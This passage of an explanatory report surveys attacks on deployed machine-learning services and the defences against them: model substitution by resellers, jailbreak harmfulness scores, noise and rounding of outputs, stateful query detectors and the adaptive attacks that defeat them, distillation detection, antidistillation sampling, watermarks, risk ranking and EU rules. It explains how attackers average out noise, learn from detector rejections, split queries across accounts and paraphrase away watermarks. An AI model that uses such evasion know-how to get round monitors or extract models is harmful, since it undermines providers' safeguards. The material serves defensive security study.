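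Miao and colleagues have since made the statistical comparison very cheap. They repeatedly prompt a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 60% of its replies, and a reseller's model picks it 15 times in 50. If the reseller were serving the genuine model, the expected count would be 30, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

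The test asks five such questions 50 times each and combines the results. On four models examined for cost, it gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents per audit. But those trials replaced one model completely with another. A hidden instruction or a different setting can make an honest model fail. The questions are also fairly easy to recognise, because they are odd and each is repeated 50 times, so a reseller could send them to the real model.

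### When the model changes after testing

Official providers also change their models, and Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that tracked shifts in ChatGPT's behaviour over time. A company may test a model's refusals thoroughly before launching a product, but if the provider later replaces the model under the same name, customers get a version the company has never tested.

With one jailbreak method, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested. A developer who tested the model through a reseller and then moved to Google would have underestimated the risk.

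Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few identity checks every day or every few thousand requests. Safety tests need more repetitions because failures may be rare. If an update raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 0.2% to 2%, a customer who reruns 50 test prompts has a 36% chance of seeing no failures, while one who reruns 200 has about a 2% chance. Some providers sell dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so that customers can finish testing an update before switching to it, but a reseller can put the same date on any model it serves.

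## Can a provider detect or blunt hostile queries?

To defend against hostile queries, a provider can return less information, train a model that is harder to fool, look for suspicious patterns in the requests, or shape its answers so that they make poor training data. All of these make attacks harder, but attackers who know about a defence have usually found a way around it. Most defences also make the service worse for honest customers.

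### Returning less

A provider can round its scores, add noise to them or return only labels. Rounding hides the small differences between outputs that some attacks depend on. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* notes that rounding disrupts the original method for recovering a ReLU network's weights. Other versions of that attack need only labels, so rounding makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it.

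Noise has a similar effect. Suppose that changing a few pixels lowers a score by 0.001, and the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every answer. The attacker learns almost nothing by comparing one answer from before the change with one from after it. But the attacker can send each version 800 times and compare the averages. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.0005, half the size of the real change, so the attacker will nearly always get the direction right. This takes 1,600 queries instead of two, though an attacker might need fewer by making larger changes to the image.

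The provider can defeat averaging by always altering the answer to a given input in the same way. *ADS-C* (2026) points out that attackers can then train a model to undo the alteration.

Some newer defences alter the scores in ways meant to mislead the attack. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) changes the scores slightly but keeps the same class on top. An attack that tries random changes and keeps the helpful ones, such as the Square Attack, may then keep a change that sets it back because the score appears to have moved the right way. This can use up the attacker's query budget. But the label never changes, so a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump gets the same answers it would without the defence.

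Altering a model's outputs also takes information away from honest customers, such as a website that needs accurate scores to set its own threshold for removing pictures. *Let Them Steal* (2026) says all defences that alter outputs share this trade-off, with stronger alterations making the service worse. It also mentions a scheme that doesn't change the answers but makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before receiving one, which requires much more computation from a heavy user than from a light one.

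### Training a model that is harder to fool

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model while training it and adds the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input, but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured that loss for 186 hardened models published up to 2024. The table compares them with the best ordinary models. The last column gives the average share of images that the hardened models still classified correctly under a standard set of four attacks.

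| Images | Largest change to any number | Best ordinary model | Ten most robust models, unaltered images | All hardened models, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 of 255 levels | 99.5% | 93.7% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 levels | 96.1% | 74.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 of 255 levels | 91.0% | 77.9% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model does much better than the average, correctly classifying 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of images under attack. But it still makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary model.

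Part of the accuracy gap exists because the best ordinary models use different architectures. When Bunzel compared each hardened ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same or the closest standard architecture, the average gap fell from 17.9 percentage points to 8.5. That is still a large loss of accuracy for an image-moderation service that rarely faces an attack.

The results under attack should understate how well a hidden model holds up, because the test includes attacks that use the model's weights. But the test covers only changes below the stated limit. It leaves out rotating a picture, cropping it or putting a sticker on the object, and these simple tricks have worked on commercial services.

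A provider can also add random noise to each input before classifying it. Unlike noise in the scores, this affects label-only attacks, because images near the decision boundary get different labels from one query to the next. Attackers can repeat those queries and take the majority answer. The noise lowers accuracy for all users unless the provider trains the model to handle it.

### Looking for requests that resemble each other

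Most evasion attacks send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image. A stateful detector stores earlier requests, or summaries of them, and looks for this pattern. The first detectors kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could evade them by spreading requests across several accounts.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, proposed a shared history for all accounts. Comparing whole images would take too long: checking one photograph against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on their server. Blacklight instead reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

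1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear. With steps of 50, for example, 103 and 107 both become 2.
2. Write the rounded values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. Turn each window into a number with a hash function, which gives identical windows the same number and even slightly different windows unrelated ones. The provider mixes in a secret value so that outsiders can't calculate the results.
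4. Sort the numbers and keep 50 from one end of the list as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the image if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of entries, typically half, with any stored fingerprint.

Changing one pixel value enough to make it round differently affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows. This replaces about 0.33 fingerprint entries on average, so the changed image still matches the original almost perfectly. Two unrelated photographs share few entries or none.

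In the original tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and the slower-starting Boundary Attack within 40 on average. It rejects each flagged query but leaves the account open. None of the five attacks tested succeeded, even when the attacker kept querying after the first rejection. The provider clears the stored fingerprints about once a day to save space, but the Blacklight team estimates that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest attack.

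### When a rejection helps the attacker

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that these results depended on attackers who didn't react to being rejected. They adapted six existing attacks to use the detector's responses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 100,000 queries, before and after adaptation. PIHA is another detector that compares image fingerprints.

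| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise method of Ilyas and colleagues, targeted | 0% → 99% | 0% → 100% | 14% → 92% |
| Square Attack, untargeted | 0% → 93% | 0% → 84% | 28% → 87% |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 0% → 82% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 91% |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 0% → 98% | 0% → 38% | 0% → 46% |

An attacker learns from a rejection that a request was too similar to an earlier one, and from an acceptance that it was different enough. The detector is therefore a second classifier, with its own boundary, that the attacker can query. At commercial services' prices, the extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per image.

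Simple repairs did not help much. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, which raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of harmless images, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with PIHA, the adapted Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time. They also considered returning random labels instead of rejecting queries, but an attacker could probably recognise random answers by their distribution, and an honest customer who sent the same photograph twice might get a wrong label the second time.

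The Blacklight paper tested its defence against countermeasures, including attacks by someone who knew the exact gradient, but a defence that passes its designers' tests can still fail against attacks devised by others.

### Detectors that consider the whole sequence

Later detectors try to use evidence that is harder to hide than the similarity of two requests. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new request to the most similar earlier ones. An evasion attack produces a recognisable tree, because the attacker tries many variations around one image, moves to a better image and repeats the process. Attacks adapted to avoid detection still have to follow this pattern. They succeeded 4.08% of the time against the new detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless requests. *AdvQDet*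 (2024), which trains an image encoder to recognise altered copies, reports stopping all six adapted attacks after about three queries on average.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a check on the model's scores. Blacklight often flags harmless stills from a security camera because they look alike. The scores for these stills should vary without a trend, whereas an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier scores, and the scores tend to move in one direction. The new detector groups similar queries, then tests whether their scores are related over time. In an ImageNet test where two in seven harmless images were camera stills, it wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless images on average, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its standard settings. Two adapted attacks failed on all the images tested, with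 a limit of 50,000 queries each.

These results address the 2023 attack, but each comes from the team that designed the defence. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't rule out other attacks. Attack methods have also improved. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* includes a randomised version that evades Blacklight, which detected nearly every run of the competing attacks.

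Stateful detectors cannot recognise an attack that sends no practice queries. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) points out that an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model sends no such queries to the target.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A popular model may receive millions or tens of millions of queries a day. If 10 million of them are legitimate, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of those raises 10,000 false alarms a day. Suppose attackers send another 1,000 queries and the detector catches them all. Only 1,000 of its 11,000 alarms, or 9%, are correct. The 0.04% rate reported for query provenance would still produce 4,000 false alarms a day, and the 0.9% rate of the stricter Blacklight would produce 90,000.

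The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. An honest customer can usually cope with one rejected picture. But if the provider closes an account at the first alarm, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of losing their account at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

A provider will investigate fewer honest customers if it waits for several alarms from the same account. Suppose the 10 million honest requests come from 100,000 customers who send 100 each, and the provider investigates any account with at least three alarms in a day. If false alarms are independent, it will investigate only about 15 honest customers. But false alarms often aren't independent. A company that sends stills from one camera all day may trigger many of them. An attacker can also stay below three alarms per account by using more accounts.

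### Finding a copier in the traffic

Because the prompts used to copy a language model can each look ordinary, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test 1,500 requests at a time. An open model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector compares the new batch with batches of past honest traffic using a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

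discrepancy = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches contain the usual mix of subjects, all three averages might be 0.30, and the discrepancy is zero. If the new batch contains many similar medical questions, the average similarity within it might rise to 0.40, and its average similarity to the old batch might fall to 0.28. The discrepancy is then 0.40 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.14. The provider sets the alarm level by comparing honest batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

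The detector flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the prompts were hostile, but only 59.0% when 5% were. It was much less sensitive with smaller batches. On a subset of the data, it caught only 4.8% of 100-prompt batches in which 10% of the prompts were hostile.

An attacker who uses many accounts can exploit this. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, the average account sent less than half a batch. A provider can pool traffic from different accounts, but honest requests then dilute the hostile ones. On a service with a billion requests a day, Alibaba's campaign at its peak would have been 0.3% of the traffic, far below the shares tested. So before pooling, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from their payment details, as Anthropic does.

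Attackers can also choose prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. In one test, this reduced detection from 84% to 70% when 5% of the prompts were hostile, but it also lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model from 76.4% to 67.4%. A slow attack could do more damage if its prompts entered the provider's records of "honest" traffic. When 5% of those records were attack prompts, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches but almost none of the new batches containing 5% attack prompts.

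### Answers that make poor lessons

If a provider can't tell which customers are copying its model, it can try to make everyone's answers less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this as the model generates text. The provider keeps its own small student model and estimates which next tokens would make that student worse if it trained on them. It then makes those tokens somewhat more likely in the answer.

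The method also makes the answers worse. On school mathematics problems, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that even this result depended on a passive attacker. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting these before training raised the student's accuracy considerably, with no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. According to *Caliber* (2026), similar defences for classifiers are also impractical for a provider with hundreds of models. The same alteration lowers a copy's accuracy by different amounts depending on the architecture, so the provider has to set the strength by hand for each model.

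*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that leaves each customer's answers as good as before. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The method groups prompts by meaning, then sets the random numbers according to the group and how many prompts from that group the account has already sent. A customer with one account gets fresh random numbers for every prompt. But if 50 accounts each send their first prompt from the same group, all 50 get the same random numbers and probably similar answers. A distiller using those accounts pays for 50 examples but learns little more than it would from one.

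This is one of the few defences that work better as the distiller spreads similar prompts over more accounts. The table shows the accuracy of three student models before training, after training on ordinary answers, and after training on the protected service's answers.

| Student and test | Before training | Ordinary answers | Protected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
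| DeepSeek-Math-7B, school mathematics | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still made 56% to 74% of the improvement they made with ordinary answers. The test also favoured the defence, because the distiller sent ten rewordings of every question, and someone who sent ten different questions would probably lose less. Diao and colleagues expect the protection to weaken for campaigns that cover many subjects, and a distiller could also try to send all similar prompts through one account. Honest researchers who test a model from several accounts would get less varied answers without knowing why.

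### Defences against several attacks

Researchers usually test a defence against one or two attacks of their choice. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compares ten defences and six ways of copying a language model under matched conditions. The main tests used 1,000 queries.

Antidistillation sampling weakened copies made by one attack, which generates its own follow-up questions, but had little effect on two others. A method that rewrites the model's reasoning had a more consistent but modest effect. Two of the traffic detectors, including the batch detector described above, detected the generated questions but could barely tell prompts taken from ordinary collections apart from honest traffic. This result qualifies the batch detector's earlier score of 100%, and some of the same researchers reported both.

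### Proving it afterwards

Some defences aim to identify a copy after someone has made it. In a common kind of text watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the provider makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the tokens from the favoured half. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 500 should come from that half, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 560 would be very unlikely by chance.

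A student model trained on marked text may learn the same slight preference for certain tokens, so the provider can query a suspected copy and count how often those tokens appear. Another test, fingerprinting, leaves the answers unmarked and checks whether the suspected copy responds to a set of unusual questions as the original does. Both tests can support a legal claim, but only after the copy has been made, and it may already be on sale.

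In the October benchmark, neither watermarks nor fingerprints were reliable evidence of copying. Of three watermarking methods, one often left no detectable signal in the student, another worked clearly only against the attack with generated questions, and the third sometimes moved its score in the wrong direction. The fingerprint test did not consistently rank copied models above unrelated ones. Watermarks might survive better in the 2026 campaigns, which collected millions of answers instead of 1,000, but the benchmark did not test them at that scale.

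A distiller can also rewrite the answers before training. Paraphrasing text marked with the third method weakened the signal and lowered the student's accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.1%, though its wording became much less like the original's. Translating the answers into French and back weakened the signal further but reduced accuracy to 48.6%.

Even a clear watermark can't show how a company obtained its training data. People post chatbot answers on public websites, and a company that collects those pages could train a model that carries the watermark without ever querying the service.

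## How should an operator judge the risk, and what do rules require?

Most defences cost money, slow the service or make it less accurate, so operators can't use them all and have to decide which attacks to deal with first. The methods for ranking attacks still depend heavily on judgement. European law requires some operators to protect their models, but the main duties start only in December 2027 and don't define how much protection is enough.

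### Comparing attacks in pairs

Security teams usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, built a counterpart for attacks on models. They listed the attributes that affect an attack's severity, such as the access it requires, the kind of harm it does and how well it performs. Eight experts then compared the attributes in pairs. For example, they judged whether data resembling the training set or control over a sensor's input is harder for an attacker to get, and by how much.

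People compare two things more reliably than they rank twenty, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and twelve attributes already make 66. The analytic hierarchy process, the method used here, sorts the attributes into groups. Experts compare attributes only within each group, then compare the groups. With four groups of three, each expert makes 18 comparisons.

The experts' answers become weights. If an expert thinks the model file is three times as hard to get as the training data, and the training data twice as hard to get as similar public data, the ratios are 6 to 2 to 1, which gives weights of 67%, 22% and 11%. The same expert should then rate the model file six times as hard to get as public data. Rating it only twice as hard would contradict the other answers, and Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise answers that were too inconsistent. Agreement among the eight experts'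 rankings was 0.75, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

An attack's severity is the weighted average of its attribute scores. Label-only evasion, evasion with a substitute model, and copying a model through queries scored highest because they require little of the attacker. Poisoning scored low despite the damage it can do, because the attacker must be able to change the training data.

The experts' weights don't suit every product. The experts rated the deployed model file as hardest for an attacker to get, which is reasonable for a cloud service but not for a phone app that stores the file unprotected. They also rated denial of service as less severe than tampering or leaks, but they did so before thieves began using stolen keys to run up six-figure bills.

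### Scoring a whole route

An attack may take several steps, so Bitton and colleagues added their attacks to MulVAL, an open-source program that finds the possible routes through a company's network to a target. Each route gets a score:

risk = impact × likelihood

The likelihood is the product of the chances of exploiting each weakness along the way. For ordinary software flaws, the chance is 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71, depending on how complex the flaw is to exploit. In a simplified example, two routes led to a fooled model:

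- **Through queries.** The attacker runs a label-only evasion attack on the public prediction service. The likelihood is about 0.6 and the impact 0.33, so the risk is 0.2.
- **Through the training data.** The attacker breaks into a web server (0.71), exploits a flaw in the database that holds the training data (0.61) and poisons the model (0.35). The product is 0.15. The impact is 0.66, because poisoning can both corrupt answers and make the model unusable, so the risk is 0.1.

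By this calculation, the company should block the query route first, but the order depends on rough inputs. The paper's formula gives 0.35 to attacks on models that perform well and 0.71 to attacks on models that perform badly, while the example reverses these values. The example is probably right, since a better attack should be more likely to succeed. Under the formula as printed, though, the poisoning route would score 0.203 and the query route 0.201, which would put the poisoning route first.

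None of these likelihoods is a measured frequency. The impact score reflects the kinds of harm but not their size, so a cancer-screening model gets the same score as one that sorts holiday photographs. The method also leaves out whether anyone wants to attack the system. The operator has to supply this missing information.

### How much do operators know?

Few operators have seen enough attacks to estimate how likely one is. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that most were not equipped to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still described practitioners' awareness as generally low. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity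 significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them.

Practitioners may sometimes be right to worry little about attacks. Grosse and colleagues suggested in their survey of access to models that practitioners worry little because few outsiders can reach their systems. An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found that an organisation's level of defence depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to be targeted.

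Training also seems to affect concern. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals and found that concern about these attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This is weak evidence of a difference between the two groups, because the p-values for work experience were 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, just either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05.

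*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* reports that most research concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Surveys can't show which group is right, because respondents can report only attacks that somebody noticed.

An operator that has had no incidents of its own can learn from other people's. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains a public catalogue called ATLAS, modelled on its older catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. ATLAS arranges techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from gathering information to doing damage. It gives every technique an identifier and links it to countermeasures and case studies, including the Cylance and Proofpoint bypasses. The techniques include building a substitute model, extracting a model through its interface and running up the victim's bill.

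A security team can cross out the techniques on the list that its product's access rules make impossible. The catalogue separates real incidents from researchers' exercises, but it contains only cases that somebody chose to publish, so the number of cases for a technique is a poor measure of how often criminals use it.

### Ranking the risks to two products

Attacks on the door camera and the image-moderation service can be roughly ranked by how likely each one is, what resources the attacker needs and how much harm it does. The rankings below are from the point of view of the company that makes the product.

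| Rank and attack | Likelihood | Attacker's cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Door camera** | | | |
| 1. A disguise practised on a purchased unit | Low; a window is usually easier | One camera and some weeks of work | A break-in, repeatable at other homes |
| 2. Copying the model from the device | Medium | Low if the file is unprotected | Lost investment; makes disguises easier to design |
| 3. Taking residents' face data from a stolen unit | Low | Theft and some technical skill | Serious, but for one household |
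| **Moderation service** | | | |
| 1. Cropping, rotating or blurring banned pictures | Near certain, every day | Almost nothing | Small per picture, but it adds up |
| 2. Copying the model through queries | Medium | About $100 for 100,000 queries at $1 per thousand | Lost sales |
| 3. Using a customer's stolen key | Medium | Low | An unexpected bill, and scores that help with evasion |
| 4. Identifying training images | Low | Many shadow models | Depends on who is in the pictures |

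Evasion is the top risk for both products. The moderation service faces constant attempts, though each success does limited harm and the operator can measure how many banned pictures get through. The camera's maker may never face a serious attempt, but evasion still ranks first because a single published disguise could work against every unit with the same model.

Invented figures show how an average loss can hide this difference. Suppose people submit a million altered pictures a year to the moderation service, 5% get through, and each costs €2 to find and remove. The annual loss is €100,000. Suppose the camera has a 2% chance each year of a published bypass, which would cost the maker €50 for each of 100,000 cameras. The expected annual loss is also €100,000, but the maker will probably lose nothing for years and then €5 million at once. A small company might not survive that, so it should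 rank the risk higher than the average suggests. The 2% is also a guess, whereas the service's operator can measure the 5%.

Stolen keys rank low here because few thieves want free image moderation. This risk would rank first if the same key also gave access to an expensive language model.

### Which rules apply?

An operator's own risk ranking doesn't determine what the law requires. The moderation service faces more frequent attacks, but it probably has fewer duties under the two main European laws on the subject.

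| Text | Status | Applies from | Door camera | Moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Possibly | Probably not |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Binding | 11 September 2026 | Yes | Usually not |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design and updates | Binding | 11 December 2027 | Yes | Usually not |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Available now | Can adopt it | Can adopt it |

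Article 15 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoning, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and "confidentiality attacks". The article does not define the last term, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, take it to cover attempts to extract the model or information about its training data.

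The act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, credit scoring and recruitment. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys, and a system may be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover. Annex III does not list image moderation for websites.

The camera is harder to classify. Annex III covers remote biometric identification but exempts systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A lock that checks each visitor against a household's list doesn't clearly fit either description. The camera might also count as a safety component, since the amended definition includes protecting property, but it would still have to meet the act's other conditions.

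The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before then, the European Union's amending regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates don't depend on the standards being ready.

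Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Separate rules already apply to the largest language models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them against attacks and give them an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

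### How much robustness is enough?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider whose image classifier is still right 75% of the time under a standard set of attacks can't tell from the text whether it complies. The article also doesn't specify how large an alteration or how many hostile queries a model must withstand.

The legal terms add to the uncertainty. Researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", but Nolte and colleagues explain that the act uses this word for resistance to accidental errors and treats deliberate attacks as cybersecurity. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to such errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, which a provider can control less easily. The article also requires protection against "model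 flaws", a term with no settled technical meaning.

Providers have to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and some risk may remain if it is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn this into specific requirements and tests. Following them is voluntary, but the law presumes that providers who follow them are compliant. The Commission asked for them by April 2025. Until they are ready, a provider's best evidence of compliance is probably a written risk assessment, backed by tests in which people who knew about the defence tried to get around it.

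### Reporting and updates for connected products

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can exchange data with other devices or networks. This includes apps that run on the user's device, but not necessarily software that customers only access remotely, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026).

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products they sold earlier. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available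 for a vulnerability, and within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

These duties may do little against a burglar's disguise. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone exploited it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count, nor does a burglar's practice on his own camera. The reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain of the exploitation, but if the camera keeps no central log, the manufacturer may never find out why a door opened.

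The wider duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where applicable, updates must install automatically by default, though users can opt out. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. A product that is also a high-risk AI system can satisfy the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 by meeting this act's security requirements, provided the manufacturer's declaration shows that the product reaches the level the AI Act requires.

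### A voluntary baseline

In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI security. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it suits services such as moderation as well as devices such as cameras. Under the standard, developers who offer a model through an API must control attacks made through the API, for example by limiting how fast customers can send queries. They should also check whether outputs let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data.

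The word "must" in EN 304 223 binds only companies that choose to follow the standard or promise to in a contract. The standard is not one of the harmonised standards that give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. It also sets no number for the query limit, so an operator still has to choose one that stops someone copying the model without blocking the operator's largest honest customers.
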